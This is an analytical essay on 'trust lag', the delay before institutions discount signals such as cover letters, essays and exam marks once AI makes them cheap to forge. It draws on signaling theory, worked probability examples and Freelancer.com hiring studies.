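# Trust lag: how long institutions rely on a signal after AI makes it cheap to forge

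## What it means to forge a signal, and how a trust lag is dated

Workers on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, apply with a price and a brief cover letter. Tailoring the letter to the job used to take effort. On 19 April 2023, the site added a button that wrote a tailored letter, and employers could not see who had used it (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*).

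An employer who still took a well-tailored cover letter as a sign of a careful worker was trusting something that almost anyone could now produce. *Trust lag* is the time between when a signal becomes easy to forge and when an institution stops giving it as much weight. The same gap can open wherever institutions judge people or machines by something AI can now produce, such as admissions essays, a caller's voice on a bank's phone line, answers to the puzzles websites use to block bots, or the test scores AI developers publish for their models. Some institutions dropped such signals within weeks, while others kept them for years.

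### Signals and the cost of forging them

A *signal* is something observable that an institution uses to judge a quality it cannot observe directly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before learning what the worker can do and must judge by the applicant's visible attributes. Spence used "signal" only for attributes that a person can change, such as education, and called fixed ones, such as age, "indices". Trust lag needs a wider sense of the word, because AI has made it possible to change some attributes that were once fixed or nearly so, such as a caller's voice, which software can now copy.

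To *forge* a signal is to produce it without having the quality that others take it to show, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Spence remarked that someone acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling", and the same is true of a student who uses a chatbot on a take-home exam that allows it. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a paper on university assessment, argues that the problem is validity rather than cheating, because once a tool open to everyone can produce the work, the mark no longer certifies that the student did it. It gives the example of a compulsory course with 1,066 students over five years. While the exam was a take-home that permitted AI, students could hand in work that overstated what they knew without breaking a rule, and between 2.1 and 5.7 percent failed each year. In 2025 the course moved to a supervised exam with the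 same content and the same examiner, and 18.4 percent failed. Other things changed along with the format, so this is only an association.

*Forging cost* is the money, time and skill it takes to produce a signal without the quality it is meant to show. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* borrows a condition from evolutionary biology: a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest. A low forging cost does damage by closing that gap. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) considers what happens when AI closes it completely or in part. If AI lets people who used to find a task hard do it as easily as those who didn't, the signal collapses. If AI halves the cost for both groups, some difference remains and the signal keeps some of its power. Suppose a good essay used to take a keen applicant four hours and an indifferent one ten. If AI halves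 both times, the indifferent applicant still has to spend three hours more than the keen one, which will put some of them off.

How useful a signal is to an institution depends on its *predictive validity*, meaning how well it predicts the outcome the institution cares about. Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, measured this for the medals awarded by Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions and scores entries against answers it withholds. Holding one medal less than a year old predicted a finish 10 to 12 percentile points higher in the next contest. Older medals predicted almost nothing, even before AI tools spread. Medals from one contest format lost 82 percent of their predictive weight after AI tools spread, but Yao attributes about half of that loss to the medals' age, because Kaggle had been phasing out the format and hardly anyone was winning new ones. A drop in predictive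 validity is therefore a reason to suspect forging, but it isn't proof.

An institution learns of such a drop through *outcome feedback*, which is later information about whether the quality was there. In Spence's account, an employer discovers what a worker can do some time after hiring them, revises its beliefs, and makes the next applicants a different offer. The delay varies greatly. Someone who hires a freelancer to build a website knows fairly soon whether it works, but an admissions office waits years for feedback on the students it admits and may never get any on the applicants it rejects.

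When an institution discounts a signal, it usually turns to a *replacement signal*, another indicator of the same quality. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler suggests replacing the cover letter with recommendations from former employers and meetings in person. Referees may well use AI to write their recommendations, but Kessler reasons that this does little harm because the signal is the former employer's willingness to stand behind the text. In an experiment by Kessler and Sara Heller, randomly chosen young workers received a short letter from their summer-job supervisor, and access to the letter raised employment by 4.5 percent over the following year.

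### Forgery, real improvement and irrelevance

A signal can also stop working without being forged. If AI tutors taught every applicant to write well, a well-written letter would no longer separate good writers from bad ones, but employers would still be getting the good writers they wanted. Or the quality being signaled may stop mattering, as quick mental arithmetic did for most office jobs once every desk had a calculator. Trust lag covers only forging. An employer who keeps trusting good letters when every applicant writes well is ranking applicants poorly, but isn't mistaken about their ability.

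Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the line between forging and improvement an exact form. Let Y be the quality that the institution cares about and f the rule by which it judges people. People learn the rule and change whatever it pays them to change. The improvement that the rule brings about is the average change in the real quality:

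I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

A rule makes people better if I(f) is above zero. If it is zero or less, the rule encourages what computer scientists call gaming, which in the simplest case means that the score changes but the quality doesn't. Miller and colleagues' running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code is public. Contributing may make people better programmers, in which case the rule improves the applicants. But it may be that skilled programmers are simply more likely to contribute, in which case extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. The list of contributions looks the same either way. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who designs a rule that makes people better must have solved a problem of cause and effect to do so.

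An institution therefore needs to measure the quality in some way that the tool cannot affect. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. Compared with the control group, students with open access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems but about 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Another group, which used a restricted version that acted as a tutor, had even higher practice scores and no such drop on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both groups were making excellent progress.

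Irrelevance is harder to tell from forging, because an institution can abandon a signal for both reasons at once. Canva, a design-software company, used to ask engineering applicants to solve textbook coding problems unaided. It now expects them to use AI tools, and Newton explains why in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. Almost half of Canva's frontend and backend engineers use such tools every day, so the old interview had become irrelevant, testing a way of working that the job no longer required. The signal was also being forged. Newton reports that AI tools solved the old questions in seconds and that some candidates were using them covertly.

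One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the institution would still want the quality if it could observe it directly and easily. Canva apparently would, at least in part. Newton insists that technical depth remains an absolute requirement and that the new interview still assesses it. So the Canva case counts as trust lag, though Canva would probably have dropped some of the old interview anyway.

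### Dating the lag

Three dates define a trust lag. The *demonstration date* is when someone first showed publicly that AI could forge the signal. The *cheap date* is when ordinary people could first do this at little cost. The *withdrawal date* is when the institution stopped using the signal or sharply reduced its weight.

The date when a signal became cheap to forge is usually the hardest to establish. Cover letters on Freelancer.com have at least three candidate dates. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023, but it cost $20 a month and a worker had to paste in each job description by hand. The site added its own button for writing cover letters on 19 April, at no extra charge on a membership plan of $8.95 a month. The earliest and latest dates are nearly five months apart, which matters a good deal if employers reacted within weeks.

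The choice between the date a forgery is first demonstrated and the date it becomes cheap can matter far more. In an invented example, a licensing board for interpreters lets candidates submit a recording of themselves at work. In January 2021, after months of specialist effort, a university laboratory publishes a synthetic recording good enough to pass. In June 2023, a phone app does the same for ten dollars. The board halves the marks for the recording in January 2024 and stops accepting recordings in September 2025.

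| Start of the count | Until the board halves the marks | Until the board abolishes the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (January 2021) | 36 months | 56 months |
| Cheap forging (June 2023) | 7 months | 27 months |

A critic can say the board failed to act for more than four and a half years, its chair can reply that it acted in seven months, and both have the dates right. In the strict sense, trust lag runs from the date forgery became cheap, which here was June 2023. Before then, hardly any candidate could have forged a recording, so the board had reasonable grounds for keeping a test that candidates nearly always took honestly. The demonstration date is used to measure how much warning the board had, which here was 29 months.

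Under this definition, a board that dropped the recording in early 2023 because of the laboratory's result would have a negative lag. A board that still accepts recordings has no withdrawal date, so its lag is only known to be at least as long as the time elapsed so far. Leaving boards that still accept recordings out of a comparison would make institutions look quicker than they are.

Institutions often withdraw their trust in a signal only partly. The Duke Chronicle (2024), Duke University's student newspaper, reported that the admissions office had stopped giving applicants' essays a numerical rating. The dean of admissions, Christoph Guttentag, attributed this to generative AI and to admissions consultants, from whom applicants could buy a better essay before chatbots made one cheap. The office still considers the essays, so there may be no good date for when Duke stopped trusting them.

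In cases like this, it makes more sense to track the weight the institution gives the signal over time, meaning how much its decisions still change when the signal changes, compared with before. The invented board gave the recording full weight for 7 months after recordings became cheap to forge and half weight for the next 20, equivalent to 7 + (0.5 × 20) = 17 months of full trust. Where records of individual decisions exist, researchers can estimate something similar, as Cui and colleagues do by tracking how closely employers' replies continued to follow the fit of the letter.

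The correct weight for a signal may still be above zero after AI makes it easy to forge. In the case Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, where AI halves the effort everyone needs to produce the signal, it keeps some of its power, and an institution would be wrong to ignore it. Duke's readers may be giving essays too much weight, too little, or about the right amount. Only the essays' current predictive validity could show which.

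### Who issues the signal, who relies on it, who pays

So far "the institution" has meant a single body that reads a signal and acts on it. Many signals involve more than one institution, as when a university issues a grade and an employer relies on it. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how universities treat a student's finished work as evidence of learning, and use it to certify competence and signal employability to outsiders. They assume that good work reflects the effort of mastering the subject.

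*From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of engineering students in India, examines what employers can learn from grades when students use AI. If students can keep up their grade average with substantial help from AI, a good average becomes easier for everyone to earn, and employers learn correspondingly less from it. Keeping AI out of the exams did not solve this, because the exams rewarded answers that students could rehearse, and students used AI to prepare. Employers' own supervised screening tests had the same weakness.

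Issuers and reliers can have different withdrawal dates for the same signal. Employers may quietly discount a grade for years while the university keeps printing it. Something similar has happened at Kaggle, though forging was not the main cause. Yao notes that the site still displays the devalued medals at face value, so anyone who hires based on a profile page has to discount them alone.

When a signal is wrong, whoever relied on it may bear the loss, as when a client pays a freelancer who can't code. Often someone else bears it. Suppose a nursing school gives a student a diploma based on coursework that a chatbot wrote, a hospital relies on the diploma to hire the student, and a patient gets the wrong dose. The student may lose too. Some of the Indian engineering students could no longer tell how much of their own work they understood.

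Withdrawing trust from a signal also causes losses, which may fall on someone other than the party that withdrew it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated the Freelancer.com market as if employers could learn nothing from written applications. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often. Workers' surplus, meaning what they gain from the jobs beyond what the work costs them, fell by 4 percent. Employers' surplus rose by less than 1 percent, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. On these estimates, employers had almost nothing to gain or lose from deciding how far to trust the applications.

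Institutions further from the loss are also less likely to get outcome feedback. The hospital will probably learn of a wrong dose, but the nursing school that still sets the coursework may not.

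## Theory: why reliance can outlast reliability

Economic theory explains well why a signal stops working once anyone can forge it easily. It explains less well why institutions keep trusting the signal afterwards, because most of its models compare a settled state before the change with a settled state after it, and trust lag happens between the two.

### What happens when the costs fall

Suppose a job is worth 100 to whoever gets it, and the employer offers it only to applicants who send a portfolio. Preparing one takes time, trouble and money worth 20 to an able applicant and 120 to a less able one. The able applicant gains 80 by applying, while the less able one would lose 20 and so doesn't apply. The employer can safely treat a portfolio as proof of ability, even if nobody learns anything by making one. Spence's 1973 model of the job market works this way.

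Now AI cuts both costs to 5. Everyone gains 95 by sending a portfolio, so everyone sends one, and the employer learns nothing from receiving it.

If AI had only halved the costs, to 10 and 60, less able applicants would also have started sending portfolios, but the employer could have asked for twice as much work and put the costs back to 20 and 120. With both costs at 5 that remedy fails, because extra work costs everyone the same. Spence's own version makes the condition exact. Able workers produce 2 and the others produce 1, and employers pay people what they believe them to produce. Each unit of education costs a less able worker a₁ and an able one a₂. A requirement of y* units separates the two groups only if

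1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂

With Spence's figures (a₁ = 1 and a₂ = ½), any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If both costs halve, the range becomes 2 to 4 units. If the costs become equal, no requirement can separate the groups.

Spence also showed that a requirement can be stable even though employers learn nothing from it, a result he described as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Suppose that half the workers produce 2 and half produce 1, and that the employer believes anyone without the required education produces only 1. If the education costs each worker less than 0.5, everyone gets it, because the employer pays educated workers the average, 1.5, and would pay anyone else 1. Nobody applies without the education, so the employer never finds out whether such people are as unproductive as it believes.

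The employer in that example, though, pays 1.5 because it knows that education no longer distinguishes one worker from another. Likewise, a university that still requires an essay but ignores it when choosing students has no trust lag under the definition used here. Measuring trust lag by the date an institution drops a requirement can therefore badly overstate how long the institution trusted it.

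### People who are good at gaming

Workers in Spence's model differ in only one respect, while people in Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) differ in two. A person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability* reflects how easily they can improve on it when somebody is. An observer sees only the resulting action. As the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, that action reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action. One of the paper's applications is credit scores, which borrowers can raise by opening and closing accounts.

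Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), expresses this in one line:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the score the institution sees, η is the natural action, γ is the person's gaming ability, m is how easily people in general can game, and β is the weight the institution gives the score. The equation includes β because people game harder when more depends on the score.

In an invented example, natural action and gaming ability vary equally from person to person and are unrelated. The weight that best fits the data is then 1/(1 + m²β²), where m is how easy gaming is and β is the weight the institution currently uses. With m at 2, an institution that keeps re-estimating can settle on a weight of 0.5, because the data it gets at that weight support 0.5. If AI makes gaming five times easier, m rises to 10 and the matching weight falls to 0.2. If the institution stays at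 0.5, its high weight attracts so much gaming that the scores it receives deserve a weight of only about 0.04, so its error is much larger than the gap between 0.5 and 0.2.

In this model the right weight on the signal falls but stays above zero. Frankel and Kartik prove that an institution interested only in accurate decisions should use a somewhat lower weight than its data support, because a lower weight discourages gaming and so improves the data. In their illustration, an institution that keeps re-estimating the weight ends up at 0.7 but would decide more accurately at 0.6. Data collected at 0.6 would support a weight of 0.75, so the institution would have to resist raising it again. A dominant search engine might manage that, but one bank among many probably couldn't, because its rivals would use the same credit data more fully and take its best customers.

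Gaming a test doesn't always make its scores less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian students, compares similar people who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on their school or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, as one would expect if wealthier families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted college performance better than the low-stakes scores did. Apparently, students who were better able to prepare for the test also tended to have more of whatever helps people at university.

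With AI, the question is again whether it helps people who have the quality more than people who don't. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) builds a model around this question. An applicant's pitch is the sum of their effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI and random noise. An evaluator sees the total and tries to infer the expertise. The outcome depends on the covariance between boost and expertise, which measures whether the two rise together.

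The table shows the result for the variances in Cowgill and colleagues' illustration (1 for expertise, 1 for noise and 2 for AI's boost). The last column is the squared correlation between pitch and expertise, which is the share of the variation in expertise that an evaluator can infer from the pitch.

| AI's help | Correlation of boost with expertise | Share of differences in expertise revealed |
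|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 50% |
| Greater for non-experts | −0.35 | 8% |
| Unrelated to expertise | 0 | 25% |
| Somewhat greater for experts | 0.35 | 45% |
| Much greater for experts | 0.71 | 67% |

With these numbers, evaluators do better than before once the correlation passes about 0.44. They could also do better if AI harmed experts' pitches so much that a poor pitch indicated expertise, but Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens much. They do think the positive case is realistic, and cite an informal test by Cleo Abram, a popular science video maker with no art training. Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. Both improved with the generator, but the artist, who could ask for particular techniques and styles from art history, gained far more. In Cowgill and colleagues' own tests of written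 pitches, AI raised evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent on average.

So an institution can't work out how much to discount a signal just from how easy it is to forge. It needs evidence about outcomes to find out who gains from the AI tool.

### How long it takes to notice

In Spence's model, employers revise their beliefs as they see how their hires turn out, but Spence looked for the point at which the revisions stop, to avoid studying a market "in a continual state of flux". Cowgill and colleagues assume that evaluators know AI is available, but concede that this may not describe recent years well, when some evaluators may not have known that applicants were using it. A simple example shows how long an institution in that position can take to catch up.

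Suppose half of all applicants for a post are qualified. Of the qualified applicants, 90 percent show the signal, and of the unqualified, 10 percent do. Out of every 100 applicants, 45 qualified and 5 unqualified people show it, so someone who shows it has a 90 percent chance of being qualified. Then a new tool lets 80 percent of the unqualified applicants show it too. Now 45 qualified and 40 unqualified people show it, and the chance falls to about 53 percent, even though each application with the signal looks as good as it did before.

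The institution can detect the change by checking how the people it accepted turned out. Each check is 4.7 times as likely to find an unqualified person under the new conditions as under the old (47 percent against 10), and only 0.59 times as likely to find a qualified one (53 percent against 90). Multiplying the ratios for all the results gives the strength of the evidence, which typically reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the new conditions after about seven checks. The strength varies with chance, since seven checks that find three unqualified people give about 12 to 1, and seven that find four give about 100 to 1.

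An institution that accepts 100 people a month and checks one in a hundred therefore needs about seven months to learn that the signal has become less reliable, plus however long it takes for a person's ability to become apparent. During those seven months it accepts 700 people, about 330 of them unqualified, compared with 70 before the signal became easy to forge. Checking one in ten would reduce the seven months to about three weeks, while an institution that checked nobody would never find out.

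Seven checks are enough here because the signal has collapsed almost completely and the institution began by thinking such a change was as likely as not. If it had put the chance at only 1 percent, seven checks would raise its estimate to about 17 percent, and it would need about 17 checks to reach odds of 20 to 1. A smaller decline is even harder to detect. If the tool raises the share of unqualified people who show the signal from 10 percent to only 20 percent, the chance that an accepted person is qualified falls from 90 to 82 percent. Detecting that change at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 98 checks, or more than eight years at one check a month.

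The share of applicants who show the signal jumps from 50 to 85 percent, which gives an earlier warning that takes almost no effort to notice. About 11 applications are typically enough to establish the jump at 20 to 1, so anyone who reads a whole pile would see it within days. But the pile would look much the same if applicants had improved, so the jump is a reason to start checking outcomes but can't replace checking them.

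An employer that never hires anyone without the signal also can't see how the group it turns away has changed. Before the tool, 10 percent of applicants without the signal were qualified. Afterwards 33 percent are, because most of the unqualified ones have acquired the signal. Spence described the same problem in 1973. If an employer's beliefs drive a group of people out of its market, it gets no experience that could change those beliefs.

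According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people generally trust video partly because faking it has been slow and costly, and the philosopher Don Fallis expects video to carry less information once deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes, become cheap and easy to make. One way to measure a signal's information is by how much it raises the probability of what it indicates. In the hiring example, the signal used to raise the probability that someone was qualified from 50 to 90 percent, or 0.85 bits. Once the signal is cheap to forge, it raises that probability only from 50 to 53 percent, or 0.08 bits. Honest applicants' signals lose this information too, just as a genuine recording becomes weaker evidence when viewers know it could easily be fake.

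Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply that deepfakes may well produce more false positives (recordings of things that never happened) and still pose a negligible threat. They compare photographs and videos to animal signals, which can be useful to the receiver without being perfectly reliable. Much depends on how often people encounter fakes. If one clip in a thousand on the evening news is false, viewers lose very little by believing what they see, however cheap the software is. The hiring example has such a bad result because it assumes that four in five unqualified applicants use the tool. Most people who film a street have no strong reason to fake anything, unlike job applicants.

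### Knowing and not acting

Seven months, or even eight years, would end with the institution knowing the truth. Some institutions know it and carry on.

An institution may keep relying on an unreliable signal because somebody else bears the losses. Suppose that each unqualified person accepted in the example does $500 of damage, and that a supervised test would bring the share of qualified people back up to 90 percent. The test would prevent about 37 bad acceptances in every 100, saving $185 per person accepted. Half of all applicants would pass, so the institution would have to test two people for each one it accepted. At $50 a sitting, the test would cost $100 per person accepted and be worth buying. But if outsiders bear $400 of each $500 loss, the institution saves itself only $37 per person accepted, and it won't buy the test even if it knows all these figures.

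If institutions are slow to drop a signal because they don't pay for the damage, they should move faster once a law or contract makes them pay. Evidence from Freelancer.com complicates this explanation. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, losing the signal hardly affected employers as a group, yet they also find that real employers became much less willing to pay extra for tailored letters after AI tools spread. The two findings are compatible because the simulation describes the market after wages have adjusted. An individual employer who kept paying extra for a letter that anyone could produce would have lost money, and that loss may be enough to change behaviour.

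Institutions also keep relying on a weakened signal when the alternatives cost too much. If the supervised test cost $100 a sitting instead of $50, it would cost $200 per person accepted and save $185, so even an institution that bore all the damage would do without it. This explains why an institution keeps collecting a weak signal, but not why it would keep giving the signal its old weight, since reading a cover letter more sceptically is free. An employer can also immediately rank the same applicants by price or past reviews. If cost is what holds an institution back, it should already have discounted the signal, and it should switch soon after a cheaper test appears.

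Institutions sometimes keep relying on a signal because a rule requires them to. For example, a city might have to award 20 of the 100 points in every public tender for a written project plan. Its officials would have to award those points even if they were sure that a chatbot wrote all the plans. One could test this explanation by looking at purchases too small for the rule to cover. If officials also give good marks to polished plans there, the rule can't be the reason.

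Trust may also, by its nature, discourage the checks that would correct it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects as well as in other people, which is "an attitude of not questioning" that something will do its job. An experienced climber doesn't think about whether the rope will hold, and so can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen thinks people need to trust some things this way because their time and attention are limited. Fallis, in *Seeing is not believing*, similarly says that it is useful to have sources people can trust without much verifying.

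On Nguyen's account, a person with this kind of trust is disposed to accept what the source delivers and to dismiss questions about whether to accept it. Reopening the matter therefore takes stronger reasons than would normally count against a belief. In the hiring example, this attitude would work mainly by reducing the number of checks, because an institution that considers the matter settled sees no point in auditing one acceptance in a hundred.

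The account also explains an inconsistency that the arithmetic can't. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable human memory is but never doubts her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, an admissions office could hold a seminar on AI-written essays and still take each essay at face value later that day.

Trust as Nguyen describes it can also end suddenly. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, Nguyen could no longer relax around other drivers, although his opinion of the average driver hadn't changed. An institution that trusted a signal in this way might ignore dozens of unpublicised failures and then drop the signal after one shocking fraud. In the hiring example, one failure should multiply the odds by only 4.7, whether or not it makes the news. So if institutions tend to drop signals after scandals more than after accumulated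 failures, that would weakly support Nguyen's explanation over slow learning. The support would be weak because a scandal also brings lawyers, journalists and new rules, which could themselves make an institution drop the signal. Nguyen is also writing about individuals, whereas in an institution the lack of questioning may come from a form with no box for doubts, which staff fill in whatever they privately think.

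### When keeping the signal is rational

An institution may be right to keep using a forgeable signal. In the hiring example, people who show the signal are still qualified slightly more often than applicants in general, 53 percent against 50. Accepting them instead of drawing lots avoids about three bad acceptances in every 100. At $500 each, that is worth about $15 per person accepted. If checking the signal costs less than that, and nothing better is available at the price, the institution should keep using it.

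*The Test-Optional Puzzle* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) makes a more general argument of this kind about American colleges that let applicants leave out their test scores. A college that requires scores can still choose how much weight to give them, including none, so under a broad set of assumptions requiring them never leaves the college worse off. The argument also applies to essays and cover letters if readers can give them the weight they deserve, but a reader who can't help being swayed by good prose might choose better without seeing the essay. The argument is also about what is best for the college, not for applicants. In Spence's model, a signaling requirement can leave every worker worse off than having none.

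A weak signal may also deter some people. In the portfolio example, a cost of 5 no longer separates able applicants from less able ones, but it still deters anyone who values the job at less than 5. The puzzles that websites use to block bots may likewise be worth keeping if solving them costs a spammer more than the spam would earn.

The weight an institution gives a signal is the best evidence of whether its continued reliance is rational or mistaken. In the hiring example, an employer that has understood the change treats someone who shows the signal as 53 percent likely to be qualified. It pays them less than before, gives them less responsibility at first or looks harder at the rest of the application. An employer that is mistaken still acts as though the figure were 90 percent. A weight that looks too low is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the institution in Frankel and Kartik's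 model deliberately gives the signal less weight than its data support in order to discourage gaming. Nothing in their model justifies giving it too much weight.

Where outsiders can't observe how much weight an institution gives a signal, they could tell it the signal's current failure rate and see whether it relies on the signal less. An institution that had underestimated the failure rate probably would. One that had already accounted for it would probably change nothing, and neither would one that knows the signal is bad but leaves others to bear the damage. Outsiders could distinguish these last two by making the institution bear the losses from its bad acceptances and seeing whether it then adopts a better test. Both methods require someone to have measured the failure rate, and an institution that has never checked an outcome could be right to keep its signal only by luck.

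## Hiring records: how fast employers discounted cover letters

Freelancer.com records every application, reply and click, so researchers can estimate how much weight employers gave a tailored cover letter before and after AI made one almost effortless to write. Two teams have used these records, and their results suggest that employers cut that weight by about half within a month after the site added its own letter-writing button. A year later, employers were still paying extra for good letters, even though the letters no longer predicted good work.

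### Two ways to score a letter

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues examined 5.8 million applications, or bids, for 114,244 jobs between 19 January and 15 September 2023. The jobs were in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, and drew an average of 51 bids each. Employers often message a few bidders privately before choosing one, and the team counted each of these messages as a callback.

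They scored tailoring by the words that a letter shares with the job post. Each word in a text gets a weight:

weight = frequency in the text × log(N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. The score compares the two lists of weights and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). It ignores style. For a job that involved adding a scrolling section to a website, a fluent letter from the site's AI tool scored 0.354, and a human's letter ending "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339. A polite letter that would have suited any job scored 0.001. The score is crude, but it predicted hiring. Before the site added the button, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher had a 17 percent better chance of winning the job.

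Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters instead. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, though the model graded only a sample of the later letters. It answered nine questions about each letter, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions asked whether the writer had engaged with the specific job, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points on the first five. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

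Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better on this scale helped a worker as much as cutting their bid by $26. Employers mainly valued engagement with the job, which was worth about $27 when scored separately, compared with about $7 for general quality.

The records also show how long workers took between opening a job post and applying, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The same worker wrote better letters when they took longer, and workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A good letter therefore worked much like the costly signal in Spence's model, even though it took only a minute or two.

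### The first month

The site launched its button in April 2023 without advance notice, and only for members on certain plans. This let Cui and colleagues compare 3,853 workers who had access with 14,395 who didn't. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in one group's letters from the change in the other's, which removes whatever affected both groups equally. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the button and may have affected the groups differently, so they had to assume that its effect had levelled off within a month.

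Access to the button raised tailoring by 19 percent on average, even though workers wrote most of their letters without it. In letters written with it, tailoring rose by an estimated 161 percent. Workers whose earlier letters were generic gained the most. Those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained less than half as much as the average worker.

It is less clear that the button increased callbacks. Access to it seemed to raise them by 5.2 percent, from a base of about 7.4 per 100 bids. But this estimate assumes that callbacks in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and it isn't robust to plausible departures from that assumption.

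Employers began discounting tailored cover letters in the first month after the launch and were still doing so when the data end in September. A given increase in tailoring raised the chance of a callback by 51.8 percent less than before the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop was larger among employers who had hired someone in the three months before the launch (51 percent) than among the rest (28.5 percent).

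Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores grew 22 percent stronger. The site calculates these scores from past jobs and reviews and uses them to rank the bids that employers see. The link between reputation and job offers hardly changed.

The 51.8 percent figure is a before-and-after comparison. The button reached the whole market at once, which left no unaffected group of employers for comparison, so anything else that changed that spring could have contributed. But there is no obvious rival explanation in the records. The number of new jobs stayed steady around the launch, as did the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. Average bids and winning bids did not visibly change either.

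### Could the link have weakened without anyone learning?

The correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks can weaken even if employers treat letters the same way as before. In a hypothetical example, employers call back 10 percent of applicants whose letters mention details of the job and 5 percent of the others. If AI raises the share of letters that mention such details from half to 95 percent, and both callback rates stay the same, the correlation falls by about 60 percent. It falls because nearly all applicants now send tailored letters, so tailoring explains less of the difference in who gets called back.

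This doesn't explain the Freelancer.com result. The 51.8 percent figure measures how much the chance of a callback rises with a given increase in tailoring. In the example, that rise stays at 5 percentage points throughout. Letters on the site also didn't become alike. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the standard deviation of letter scores rose from about 3 points before ChatGPT to 4.6 in 2024, and AI-written letters scored far above the average.

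The figure could still have fallen without any change in how employers judged letters, if extra tailoring stops helping beyond some point and AI pushed most letters past it. To check, Cui and colleagues sorted letters into ten bands, using the same cut-offs before and after the launch. After the launch, letters in the higher bands still got more callbacks than those in the lowest, but the advantage of each higher band had shrunk.

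A subtler objection is that employers may have been responding to an applicant's understanding of the job, which used to go along with matching words, rather than to the words themselves. The button supplies the words without the understanding, so the link between matching words and hiring would weaken even if employers read letters just as they always had.

The best evidence against this comes from letters written without the button. Tailoring in those letters should still have reflected the worker's understanding of the job, but its link with callbacks fell by 36 percent, compared with 70 percent for letters written with the button. Employers had apparently begun to doubt tailored letters in general. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of those workers were probably using ChatGPT, which the site's records don't show.

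The difference between experienced and inexperienced employers is also evidence of learning. Both drew on the same pool of workers, so a mechanical effect should have been about equally large for both, unless they were posting different kinds of jobs. Employers therefore probably did start reading letters more sceptically, though 36 percent may be a better estimate of the change than 52 percent.

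Employers can't have learned to discount cover letters mainly from bad hires, because most employers on the site hire for one-off projects. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the average employer posted fewer than two jobs in the 23 months before ChatGPT. News about AI may have made employers suspicious, and so may the letters themselves. Two of the letters generated with the button for the scrolling job contain the words "I understand that you need to add a horizontal scrolling section". Applicants used the button for about one letter in six after its launch, so an employer with 51 bids would typically have received eight or nine such letters. Anyone who read that many could have noticed the repeated wording before hiring anybody.

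### When the lag starts and ends

Employers halved the weight they gave to tailoring less than a month after the button launched and about five months after ChatGPT's release. Cui and colleagues can't say how much employers had already reacted to ChatGPT when their data begin, seven weeks after its release.

Galdin and Silbert's records go back further, to before ChatGPT, when a letter that scored three points higher had a 30 to 40 percent better chance of winning the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and was down to about 10 percent after the button arrived. Letter scores rose sharply only when the button arrived, so employers may have started to discount letters before most letters had changed. The timing is imprecise, though, because each estimate pools two months of data.

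There is a good case for dating easy forgery from the button's launch, which reduced the work to one click. Before that, pasting the post into ChatGPT and copying the letter back can't have saved much time, because an application written without AI took only a minute and a half on average, including reading the post.

It is harder to say when the lag ended, because employers never entirely stopped rewarding good letters. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with March to July 2024, using Galdin and Silbert's estimates.

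| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point on the letter | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

By 2024, better letters had no measurable link to whether workers would do the job well. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect even half as large as the old one. Yet employers still favored a better letter as much as a $15 lower bid. They also seemed to like letters written with the button. Among applications with the same letter score, price and reputation, using the button helped a worker about as much as cutting the bid by $23. Only paying members could use the button, so employers may have been responding to something else about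 those workers.

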